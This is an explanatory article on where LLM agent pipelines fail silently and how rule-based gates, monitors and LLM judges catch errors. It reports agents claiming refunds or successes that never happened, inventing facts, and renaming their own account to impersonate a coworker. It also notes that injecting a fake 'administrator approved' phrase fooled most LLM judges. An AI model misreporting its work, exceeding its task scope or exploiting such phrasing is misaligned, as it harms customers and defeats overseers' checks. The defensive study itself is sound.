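# Failure points in LLM agent pipelines and how rule-based checks catch them

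## What an agent pipeline is and what a rule-based check does

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it can call tools (such as a document search, a booking system or a payment service), read the results and decide the next step. A task takes many steps, each using what earlier steps produced, and this sequence is the agent's pipeline. An error at one step, such as using an outdated document, can carry through to the end of the run without anyone noticing.

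The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds its input, runs the tool calls it requests, and records them. Under the definition in de Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness needs a loop, an interface to tools, some management of what enters the model's input, and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Code that blocks the cancellation is such a control, but a line in the instructions asking the model to respect the refund policy is not. Such code is a rule-based check if it gives the same verdict on the same input and calls no model.

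### One run, from request to report

The running example is an invented case in which a customer writes to an airline's agent, "I can't travel on Friday. Please cancel booking R7 and refund me." R7 is a non-refundable economy ticket booked three weeks ago. The airline's rules follow those in *τ-bench* (2024), a standard test of customer-service agents, and its successor *τ²-Bench* (2025). More than 24 hours after booking, an economy passenger can cancel only if the airline has cancelled the flight or the passenger has travel insurance, which covers illness and bad weather.

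The harness puts the customer's message into the model's input, along with the airline's instructions and a list of tools. The agent first requests a search for the fare policy, and the harness runs it and returns passages. This step is called retrieval. In Anthropic's programming interface for the Claude models, developers pass each passage as a structured block with its source, title and text, so code can identify which document came back.

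Next the agent drafts an answer and cites clause 7 of the fare policy, which allows insured passengers to cancel. A citation can be structured data too. Anthropic's citation format includes the quoted text, the document's number, and the character positions where the quotation starts and ends. A few lines of code can extract the text at those positions in the document and compare it with the quotation. The format does not guarantee a citation for every statement, so the code has to handle statements without one.

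The agent then reads its memory, which consists of notes kept across conversations. One note from an earlier session reads "customer has travel insurance". Based on the clause and the note, the agent proposes an action, a call to the cancellation tool with R7 as its argument. The harness again receives the full proposal before anything runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, can pass the name and arguments of any proposed tool call to a script that the operator supplies, and the script can stop the call. After cancelling, the agent saves a new note about R7 for future sessions.

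Finally, the agent sends the customer a message: "I have cancelled R7 and refunded €420. Your insurance covers cancellation due to illness." The first sentence is the work report, the agent's own account of what it did and what resulted. The second is the justification, the reasons it gives. Neither sentence is evidence that anything happened. That evidence is in the trace, the harness's record of every tool call with its arguments and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trace" more broadly, for the full transcript including the model's reasoning. The narrower sense is more useful for checking because it leaves out the reasoning, which the model writes itself. The same guide distinguishes an agent's message that a flight is booked from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database.

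Something can go wrong at every one of these steps.

| Step | One thing that can go wrong | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer has two bookings and the agent picks the wrong one | The message and the list of bookings |
| Retrieval | The search returns last year's policy, which a newer one has superseded | Version and date of the document |
| Citation | Clause 7 exists but does not contain the quoted sentence | The quotation and the document |
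| Memory read | The insurance belonged to an earlier trip | The note and the insurance records |
| Memory write | The agent saves "customer is always insured" | The new note and the insurance records |
| Action | The tool cancels a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel | The call's arguments and the booking record |
| Work report | The agent reports a refund that it never made | The message and the trace |
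| Justification | The agent gives illness as the reason, though the customer never mentioned it | The two messages |

The right-hand column contains only text and structured data that pass through the harness or sit in the airline's own systems. Checking this data doesn't require access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running), so a company can check an agent whose model it rents from someone else. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) applies 25 such checks to an in-car assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. The checks use the conversation, the declared argument types of each tool, and earlier tool results. One check compares every identifier in a proposed call with the identifiers that tools have already returned. It blocks the call if, for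 example, the agent tries to navigate to a destination code that no tool has returned.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an error message, such as a timeout error when the booking system is down and the agent tries to cancel a booking. A silent failure is a wrong result without any error message, and every row of the table above can be one. Silent failures often happen because a tool checks only the form of a call. For example, the airline policy in *τ-bench* includes a warning to the agent that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules.

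How common silent failures are depends on the system. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran the small model GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had raised an error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures were silent errors of meaning. By contrast, *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production systems to output that the next program could not parse, which tends to halt a pipeline visibly.

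Agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted at most one fault per run in the tools of six models, none of them a current flagship. The agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when it was an explicit error and in 58.8% when it was a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of runs with no planted fault. Adding an instruction to check each result made no difference.

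*SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) sent malformed queries to commercial interfaces from 27 vendors. Many servers gave the same response to a query they could not interpret as to one that matched nothing. Twelve models working with these services detected the failure in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that nothing existed. When a service had stated its constraint in machine-checkable form, all 111 bad queries produced an error, but when the constraint was stated only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. A rule-based check puts a constraint into a form that software can test, so that violating it produces an error instead of a silent failure.

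### The check as a function

In its general form a check takes the proposed step and the current data and returns one of three verdicts:

check(proposed step, current data) → pass, reject or unresolved

In the airline example, the proposed step is cancelling R7, and the data are the insurance records. The check returns *pass* if the records contain a policy for R7 that is valid today, and *reject* if they contain none or an expired one. If the insurance database does not respond, or has two contradictory entries for R7, the check returns *unresolved* because it lacks the information to decide. Missing data is neither an approval nor an error, so it needs this third verdict. An unresolved case can go to a person.

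A gate is a check that runs before a step takes effect and can stop it. Reddy and colleagues define theirs as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". Their gates read data but never change it. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try another plan. A check that runs later, on the trace or the finished message, can still catch the error, but only after the step has taken effect.

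A rule-based check can detect a wrong answer without having the right one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the example of asking a database how many records meet a condition, how many do not, and how many there are in total. The first two numbers must add up to the third. If the server has silently ignored the condition, both counts equal the total and their sum is twice what it should be. When a quarter of the calls had faults, a harness with checks like this gave wrong answers 3.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% without them. It reduced wrong answers by declining to answer some tasks, and it answered only 67% overall.

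Checks make mistakes too. A false block is a correct step that a check stops. Precision is the share of a check's rejections that were right, and recall is the share of all real errors that it rejects. A check can have high precision and low recall. For example, a gate that rejects only tickets without insurance may never block a correct cancellation, but it will miss every insured passenger who cancels for a reason the insurance does not cover. A deterministic rule can also be consistently wrong. One of the gates that Reddy and colleagues wrote, for baggage allowances, rejected 42 calls, 40 of them wrongly.

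A check can also crash, hang, or return unresolved. The design is fail-open if the step then goes ahead and fail-closed if it stops. Reddy and colleagues chose fail-open so that a bug in a gate would not block correct work. Claude Code is also fail-open by default, and Anthropic's documentation shows how easy this is to miss. If the operator mistypes the path to a checking script, the script never starts and every call goes through. A script that prints nothing and exits with code 1, the usual Unix sign of failure, does not stop the call either; it has to exit with code 2. Operators can set a script to block on failure instead, which seems better for an irreversible cancellation but probably does more harm than good for a document search.

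### Judges and self-review

The common alternative to a rule is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's output or run is correct. Judges can read free text and handle cases for which nobody wrote a rule. Anthropic credits them with flexibility and nuance, and faults code-based checks for rejecting valid variations that don't match the expected pattern. Both points are true, which is why most real systems use both rules and judges.

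But a judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice, with the same settings and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, at zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts varied across ten identical runs on 10 of 50 items. These rates may not apply to approving tool calls, which is a different task from comparing two answers. Still, a gate is hard to audit if it might block a cancellation one day and allow an identical one the next.

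The evidence behind a judge's verdict matters more. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service runs and found that in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed a success that the database contradicted. Five judge models, each tested with five prompts, could barely tell these runs from real successes because they took a confident closing message as a sign of completion. Their best score was 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Giving a judge the power to block results did not solve the problem in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*. Without a test result to go on, the judge left about 70% of answers wrong whether it could block them or only advise.

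Asking the model to review its own work has a similar weakness. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their solutions 99.5% of the time, and when they reported an error, they were right in 93% of cases. But they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and barely half of the solutions they passed were correct. These agents could at least run tests. If the airline's agent only rereads its note about the insurance, it has no new evidence and will accept the note again.

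### What a pass establishes

Each passed check establishes one narrow fact, such as that the document exists and is the current version, that the quoted sentence appears in it, that the insurance is valid for R7 today, or that the refund matches a call in the trace. The cancellation can still be wrong when all of these hold, because the customer wrote only "I can't travel on Friday" and no database records whether that means illness. Bouchekir and colleagues found the same limit with their in-car assistant. Code could confirm that the agent had asked the driver a question and received a yes, but could not determine whether the agent should have asked. Ambiguous requests were the weakest category, with success in all three attempts on 40% of tasks, compared with 70% for tasks that tested whether the agent made things up. Each group had ten tasks, so the gap is rough.

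The data can also be wrong. If a clerk attached the insurance to the wrong booking, the check will pass R7 every time. The log entry for a pass should therefore record the fact and the data behind it, such as "insurance record valid for R7 at the time of the call", rather than "verified", which the next reader will take to mean the whole answer was checked.

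## Finding the step where an error entered

Suppose the airline discovers a month later that it should not have refunded R7. The €420 payment is the symptom, but the error may have entered much earlier, for instance when the agent saved "customer has travel insurance" without recording which trip the insurance covered. Stricter refund instructions would leave that note in place, and the next session would read it again, so the investigator has to trace the error from the payment back to the note.

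This takes the full log of the run, meaning the trace plus the messages that the agent wrote. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the symptom. This is the step where the wrong answer or action became final, or where the run stopped without a result.
2. Go back to the first wrong state. "State" covers everything that later steps read, such as the plan, saved notes, messages between agents and database records. Skip mistakes that the agent went on to repair.
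3. List what carried the error forward, meaning each later step that read the wrong item and each place where a copy of it ended up.
4. Search the log for anything that contradicts the error. Note whether an agent saw it, mentioned it or acted on it.
5. At each point on this path, ask which check could have seen the error with the data available at that moment.

For R7, the path runs from the note to the proposed cancellation to the refund. The insurance record contradicts the note, but no step looked up that record. A check that compared the two when the agent read its memory would have stopped the error two steps before the refund.

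Careful readers can disagree about which step introduced an error. *DeFA* (2026), a method that links steps by what each one uses, gives an example in which a web-browsing agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 outputs a wrong count. All three steps lie on the path to the wrong count. *DeFA* has an LLM judge whether correcting a given step and continuing the run from there would have led to success, and it selects step 16. Other researchers look for the earliest deviation, or for the first error from which the agent never recovered. These definitions often point to different steps in the same run, which matters when comparing accuracy figures.

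### A run that waited 81 turns

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with internal websites, a chat system and coworkers played by a language model. In one task, the agent must get the location of a code repository from a coworker called Alex Turner, copy the repository and start a server. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced a released run of this task by Amazon's Nova Pro model.

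The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. In its last 81 turns, the agent only repeated that it was waiting for Alex Turner to reply.

The first wrong state came near the beginning of the run. The agent was using the chat system as an administrator, and its second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later, it had changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". Wang and colleagues trace the error to the agent's decision to alter the staff directory instead of searching it.

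Next the agent guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, without success. It then opened a private chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". In every later turn, the agent repeated the false belief that it had asked Alex. This message was arguably the decisive error, since Alex might have answered despite the renamed account.

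Two details in the log contradicted the agent. The directory listed two users called Alex Turner, and the header of the chat window showed Mike Chen's name. No step in the run acted on either one.

Wang and colleagues name three checks that would have helped:

- A scope rule would block changes to the directory, because this task only needs to read it.
- A recipient check would compare the account about to receive a message with the person named in the task. It should use an account number saved before the run, because a search by name would now find two Alex Turners and have to return *unresolved*.
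- A stall rule would hand the run to a person after a fixed number of identical waiting turns.

All three need only the task, the proposed call and the log. Restoring the agent to an earlier saved state, a common recovery method, would not have undone the damage, because the account in the chat system would still have the wrong name. The case also shows why the log is a better starting point than a summary. According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmark's paper describes the agent as renaming another user, while the released log shows it renaming itself.

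### What 95 failed runs had in common

A single run may not be typical, so Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of reading to 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide up a task. The runs come from two public collections. The first, Who&When, contains 184 failures on question-answering tasks. The 58 labeled "hand-crafted" come from Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code. In the 126 labeled "algorithm-generated", a manager agent assembled a team of experts for each question. For every run, a human marked the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, whose correction would have avoided the failure. The second collection, MAD, supplied only seven of the 95 runs, too few to analyze separately.

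For each run, the researchers filled in an "episode record" with 38 fields. The fields cover the origin of the error, the steps that reused it, the symptom, any contradicting evidence and what happened to it, any detection and response, and the controls that could have reached the error.

Separate instances of Claude filled in these records, each reading one log in full. The study does not report a measure of agreement between human annotators, so the nearest substitute is a comparison with the human labels in Who&When, which Claude did not use. Claude's choice matched the human label exactly in 45% of 88 runs and was within one step of it in 59%. Agreement within one step was 66% on the algorithm-generated runs and 45% on the hand-crafted ones. The hand-crafted result is arguably more impressive because those runs are longer. A random guess would land within one step only about 9% of the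 time in a hand-crafted run of median length (33 steps), compared with about 30% in an algorithm-generated run of median length (nine steps). Some disagreement is expected because the records mark the earliest deviation rather than the decisive step. Claude placed the origin earlier than the human label in 37 runs and later in 11.

**Errors entered early.** In the Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom appeared a further 67% of the run later. In 71 of the 95 runs, the first error was in the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest group of origins, at 42%. Another 26% were fabrications, where an agent asserted something it had never looked up or passed a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which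 then reported success.

In 68 runs (72%), the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the symptom appeared, but in 60 of those (88%) no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31%), but no response in any run fully removed the wrong state. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind the old one, so the same loop returned in another form. If a gate rejects a call with only "call refused", it can lead the agent to try again from the same assumption. The rejection message should therefore name the wrong item, such as the insurance note, and the harness should correct or delete it.

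Wang and colleagues also recorded which controls would have seen and reached each error. Several could apply to the same run.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent LLM judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Written task contract with goal, limits and acceptance criteria | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again before acting | 43% | 17 runs |
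| Stall or stopping rule | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance required for stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
| Rules applied to each tool call | 32% | 3 runs |

The judge applies to the most runs, while provenance is most often the most direct control. Most of the runs where provenance was the most direct control began with a fabrication, which a rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected. The low figure for rules on tool calls is weak evidence about gates in general, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. An airline agent that can issue refunds does act on such systems, so the figure may not apply to it.

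These figures are an LLM's estimates of what would have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The estimate for LLM judges seems the least reliable, because the annotator knew that each run had failed and a judge working live would not. The study also includes no successful runs. Some successful runs may contain contradictory observations too, and a check that stopped at every contradiction would block them. The 72% figure is therefore a rough upper limit on what such checks could catch and does not measure their precision.

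### A fault in the harness

The study's most solid result needed no annotator. Wang and colleagues repeatedly found Magentic-One runs that ended after the model provider's content filter refused a request from the orchestrator and returned an error. The experiment's own script then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

They searched the text of all 184 Who&When logs for this crash and found it in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%) and in none of the other 126 logs. In 25 of the 26, the script supplied the answer. The human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of those 25 runs and another agent, mostly the web browser, in 21. Those agents may well have made mistakes earlier, but a label that names only an agent can't show that the harness wrote the answer. A developer who trusted the labels might work on the web browser and leave the crash unfixed.

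Before an answer goes out, a short rule-based check confirms that the answer matches a message from an agent and that no provider error ended the run.

### Why a failure label is not a location

A good set of failure categories lets teams count failures, but a category that describes the symptom doesn't locate the origin. Wang and colleagues also labelled their runs with MAST, a list of 14 failure modes for multi-agent systems. The 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread results and 2 defective task descriptions. A verifier would have needed to look at different data for each kind.

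Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) designed a taxonomy to deal with this in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. It assigns each failure one of 65 types, a workflow stage, the capability involved (such as reasoning or carrying out actions), and a source, which can be the agent, something outside it, or both. The source is the agent if a tool call fails because the agent invented an argument, external if the request was valid but the service was down, and mixed if the service returned a malformed response that the agent did not validate. The stage is where the defect entered, if the evidence shows it, and otherwise where it first became visible.

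Two people applying the scheme independently agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 to 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The types also covered 68 of 69 failures from later papers. The scheme is meant for people to use when labeling failures, so it has no accuracy figure for finding the faulty step.

Li and colleagues applied it to 1,196 failures from public GitHub projects and 397 from research papers. On GitHub, 65% of failures occurred while the agent was carrying out actions, compared with 14% in the papers. Of those GitHub failures, 61% had an external source. Wang and colleagues instead found wrong beliefs and decisions, most likely because the two teams looked at different kinds of data. Developers report crashes they can see, while the full log of a benchmark run also shows bad reasoning. Li and colleagues warn against treating their percentages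 as real-world rates. A team deciding which checks to write first is better off counting the failures in its own logs.

### Automating the search

For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 170 failed runs by finding the first error from which the agent did not recover. This took about 22 minutes per run. Misread tool output accounted for 21% to 34% of these errors, depending on the system, and malformed tool calls for at most 2%. Mulian and colleagues gave a much higher share for unparseable output, but their figure comes from production incidents. Checking the format of calls may prevent many crashes and still miss most of the errors that make a run fail without crashing.

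Barke and colleagues then built a tool, AgentRx, to find the step automatically. It converts the log into a standard format, and an LLM writes constraints based on the declared formats of the agent's tools, the company's policy if there is one, and the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then hold. For example, an agent looks up a product and reports 11 available T-shirt options. The guard is that the agent has just used the product tool, and the assertion is that the reported number equals a count of the options in the tool's response. Code evaluates constraints like this one, and an LLM evaluates those that need interpretation. AgentRx records each violation with its evidence. An LLM judge uses this record to choose the step and the category of failure, and it can overrule a violation.

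The table compares the judge alone with the best AgentRx configuration for each group of runs. Each figure is the share of runs in which the tool identified the same step as the human annotators.

| Runs | Median length | Judge alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 36 steps | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash, cloud-service incidents | 3 steps | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 33 steps | 32.6% | 36.4% |
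| Mixed runs from two earlier collections | 10 steps | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Accuracy in naming the category rose from 31–59% to 46–66%. The constraints clearly helped in retail, where a written policy and structured tools provided something to test. On Flash, a checklist of failure types without constraints gave the best step accuracy. Picking the best configuration for each group also makes the tool look somewhat better than it is. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, which announced an earlier version tested on 115 runs, reports a gain of 23.6 percentage points over prompting alone, well above any gain in the newer table. Generating the constraints in a single pass raised the cost from $0.05 to $0.18 per run.

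A true violation can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. Much later, the provider's content filter blocked a request, and AgentRx attributed the failure to the block. The block was real, but the earlier error had already ruined the run. This is why the procedure above requires working back from the symptom even when the log contains an obvious crash.

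AgentFixer, the system by Mulian and colleagues, runs fifteen validators on the prompts, inputs and outputs of each model call. Four are rule-based and look for strange characters, excessive repetition, Python syntax errors, and details that changed between input and output. The other eleven are LLM judges that check, for example, whether the instructions contradict themselves. Mulian and colleagues do not report how accurately AgentFixer finds the faulty step. They acknowledge that many flagged issues do not cause a failure, so a developer would have to sift through the flags to find where an error began.

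Mulian and colleagues got a more useful result by comparing a failed run with another model's successful run of the same task. Over 26 such pairs, an LLM given both runs explained the failure better than one given only the failed run in 12 cases, and equally well in the other 14. In one task about the days left on a subscription, the LLM given only the failed run attributed the error to the agent that wrote the final answer. With both runs, it found that an earlier agent had rounded the number wrongly. The researchers judged the explanations by hand, so the evidence is suggestive, but the method takes little extra work wherever a successful run exists. They also used their diagnoses to revise the system's prompts, after which the share of 204 web tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose from 38% to 46% for Llama 4 and from 47% to 52% for GPT-4o.

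AgentScope, the tool presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026), breaks the diagnosis into smaller questions. It turns a run into a graph of linked steps, uses an LLM to test for each of ten failure types separately, and then selects the error that best explains the outcome. On 303 runs with planted faults, it identified the exact step in 28% to 35% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it was given the correct answer, compared with 1% to 18% for LLM judges that read the log directly. On the hand-crafted Who&When runs, AgentScope reached only 22% to 26%, and with GPT-5.1 a plain judge did about as well. Part of the gap arises because the Who&When labels generally mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. On long runs, these tools are still wrong more often than right, so their answer is best used as a suggestion about where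 to start reading.

Fixed rules can do much better on the errors they cover. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults of six types in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A checker with eight rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds without an eligibility check and refunds of the wrong amount. It identified the exact step each time and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. An LLM judge told to check every step identified the right one for 84% of the faults it detected. But the eight rules caught none of the other two types, an invented promise in the reply and a call to the wrong tool. A ninth rule requiring a fixed order of tools caught all 50 wrong-tool faults, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. The rules were written for the same desk that received the faults, so recall is likely to be lower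 on other systems.

### Where a check could stand

Once the origin of the error is known, the remaining step is to decide where to put the check and what it should read. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, separates rules about a single tool call, rules about the text of an answer, and rules about the order of steps. One kind of rule may miss an error that another catches easily. For example, an agent that searches a catalogue before fetching a product may describe the product correctly and still break a rule that allows only a direct fetch. The workflow's owner decides whether the extra search matters.

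The table applies this to the kinds of error origin that Wang and colleagues recorded and shows what share of their 95 runs each accounts for. The largest group is also the hardest for fixed rules to catch, because a decision can be wrong without breaking any of them.

| Kind of origin | Share of runs | Where a check could stand | What it could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% | Before the action, where a written rule exists; otherwise a judge or a person | The proposed call with the policy and the limits of the task |
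| Invented fact or placeholder | 26% | Before a claim enters memory or a tool call | The claim or argument with earlier tool results |
| Misread or dropped tool result | 11% | Before the next step uses the agent's reading | Numbers and identifiers in the agent's statement with the tool's response |
| Garbled handoff between agents | 8% | At each handoff | The task text received with the user's original request |
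| Fault in a tool's interface | 7% | When the tool returns | The response with the declared format and with related results |
| Defective task description | 4% | Before the first step | The request with a list of required details |
| Fault in an outside system | 1% | When the tool returns | The response with a second reading or a status record |
| Answer written by the harness | Counted separately | Before the final answer goes out | The answer with the agents' messages and any provider errors |

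## Deciding which errors a fixed rule can catch

A fixed rule can catch a failure if code can detect that failure from the proposed call and the data the harness holds at that moment, with no interpretation. This data includes anything the harness has kept from earlier in the run, such as a running total. A rule that meets this condition is state-decidable.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of gates for agents, uses the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money. One of its policies caps the total it may pay to any recipient in a day. The harness keeps a total for each recipient and day, and before a transfer the gate tests

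amount already sent to this recipient today + proposed amount ≤ cap

If the daily cap is €500 and €420 has already been sent to a supplier, the gate rejects a further €100 because the total would be €520. The date has to come from a clock that the harness controls, because otherwise the agent could get a new allowance by entering tomorrow's date.

Another policy forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access. The harness can enforce this with a single yes/no flag, which it sets on revocation and checks before every send. The hard part is defining "send". Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, discusses a very similar rule, that a program may not send messages after reading a file, and points out that it works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message. For an assistant, these include calendar invitations and shared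 documents. The assistant must also have no way to change the flag.

The last policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. Looking up the recipient is easier than recognising personal data. A text pattern can find a card number, but it won't recognise "the new man in accounts, who is off for chemotherapy" as personal data. An LLM judge or a trained classifier has to interpret the email, and it will sometimes be wrong. A company that can't accept those errors can use a stricter rule that blocks all free-text email to recipients who are not on the list. As Schneider notes, enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but it can stop acceptable behaviour too.

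When the answer to the test is no, the remedy depends on the reason. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes a mechanism that cannot observe the relevant events from one that observes them but cannot work out the verdict. If a customer cancelled the insurance by phone and nobody recorded it, neither a rule nor a judge can detect the cancellation, so such calls need to be recorded. If the data is there but needs interpretation, as with the email, a judge may succeed where a rule fails.

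*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examined the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks and found that fixed code could enforce 74% of them, often just by validating a tool's arguments. That figure relies on the researchers' own judgement of what code can enforce, and the share would probably be lower for requirements about good service or sensible advice.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

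Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Such a monitor can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties. The term is technical and covers harmless policies as well as dangerous ones. A policy is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite prefix of the run, meaning the steps up to some point:

If a run violates the policy, there is a step after which every possible continuation also violates it.

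For the payment cap, this is the transfer that takes the total over the limit. Nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the breach.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties because it works under three constraints. It observes only one run, so its verdict can't depend on what would have happened in others. It must base that verdict on the steps so far and the one about to happen. It also has to reject a bad run at some definite step, because otherwise it would never stop the run.

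A fixed rule that checks a single run as it happens cannot enforce some reasonable policies. Suppose an airline requires that its agent's decisions never depend on a customer's nationality. Checking this requires knowing what the agent would have done for a different customer, which a single trace doesn't show. An auditor can test it by running pairs of cases that differ only in nationality. The rule also can't catch a violation of "Every customer eventually gets an answer", because the answer could still arrive however long the customer has waited.

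Some safety properties are unenforceable too. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. One policy in the paper requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After three ticks without a delivery, nobody has broken the policy yet, so the monitor has no reason to intervene. The fourth tick breaks the policy, and the monitor can't prevent that tick. A policy that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure is enforceable, because the monitor can refuse the login.

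An airline's gate can enforce "no refund until 24 hours after a change of bank details", but not "every refund within seven days". The harness can instead raise an alarm on day five, while a person still has time to meet the deadline.

### Why no gate can ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed

Ray extends this theory to gates on irreversible actions, such as payments and emails. The gate's inputs are the actions that have taken effect, the proposed action, and reliable answers to a fixed set of yes/no questions. The gate must be *sound*, meaning it never lets a run break the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it never blocks or changes an action in a run that complies.

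Ray proves that a gate can meet both conditions if and only if the policy is a safety property and code can always work out whether the run so far is still acceptable. (The theorem assumes that at least one run complies.) The gate only has to keep track of the state and refuse any action that would make the run unacceptable.

"Every payment is eventually confirmed" shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the agent proposes a payment:

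1. The payment could be followed by a confirmation, and that run would comply. A transparent gate therefore has to allow the payment.
2. Once the gate allows it, the money is gone.
3. If no confirmation ever comes, the run breaks the policy, and the gate has no action left to block.

Waiting longer doesn't help, because a confirmation could always arrive at the next step. The general proof works the same way. If a bad run looks repairable at every step, a transparent gate has to allow each step, so it allows the whole run.

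The usual solution is to change the policy to "no payment without an earlier confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate can enforce with a flag. Another option is to hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. Edit automata, a type of monitor from earlier theory, can do this, but only for actions that can wait. If the confirmation can only come after the payment, as with a supplier's receipt, the best option is an alarm for payments still unconfirmed after a set time.

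### When nobody can analyse the rules in advance

A developer may also want a tool that examines a set of rules before deployment and reports whether a given rule can ever reject anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that this question is undecidable (no program can answer it correctly in every case) if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program. A developer could then write a rule that rejects only if some program eventually halts, and no general method can determine whether programs halt.

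The rule would still run and return a verdict on every call, but the developer couldn't rely on a tool to analyse every possible rule set in advance.

Payment caps and revocation flags avoid the problem. Ray describes a restricted language in which totals only go up, each recipient has a separate total, and rules compare totals only with fixed numbers. Once a total exceeds the cap, its exact value no longer matters, so an analysis tool can treat all higher values as the same and search a finite set of cases. The daily cap fits because each day gets a new total and the old one never goes back to zero. Letting rules compare one total with another can remove the guarantee of a finite search.

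### What changes when the gate relies on a judge

The theorem assumes correct answers to the gate's yes/no questions. If a judge answers "does this email contain personal data?", a wrong answer can make the gate allow a violation or block a legitimate action. If the judge gives a risk score, the operator can lower the blocking threshold to miss fewer violations, but the gate will then block more legitimate actions. The information available to the judge limits how good this trade-off can get. More judges reading the same text may bring a system closer to that limit but not past it, while new data, such as a customer record, can raise the limit.

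Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions (97 legitimate, 35 violations) from AgentDojo, a test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions. The judges' AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen legitimate case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Ray set thresholds to keep missed violations to 5%, every judge blocked everything, because the data contained too few violations to support a looser threshold. With a 10% target, the open model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. Ray gave the judges only the instructions, and they might do better with the conversation and the full tool call.

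Text can also mislead a judge. Ray added one short phrase claiming an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, 8 of 11 judges then missed a larger share of violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Such a phrase can't mislead the payment cap, because the gate reads only the recipient, the amount and the date.

### The same runs scored by rules and judges

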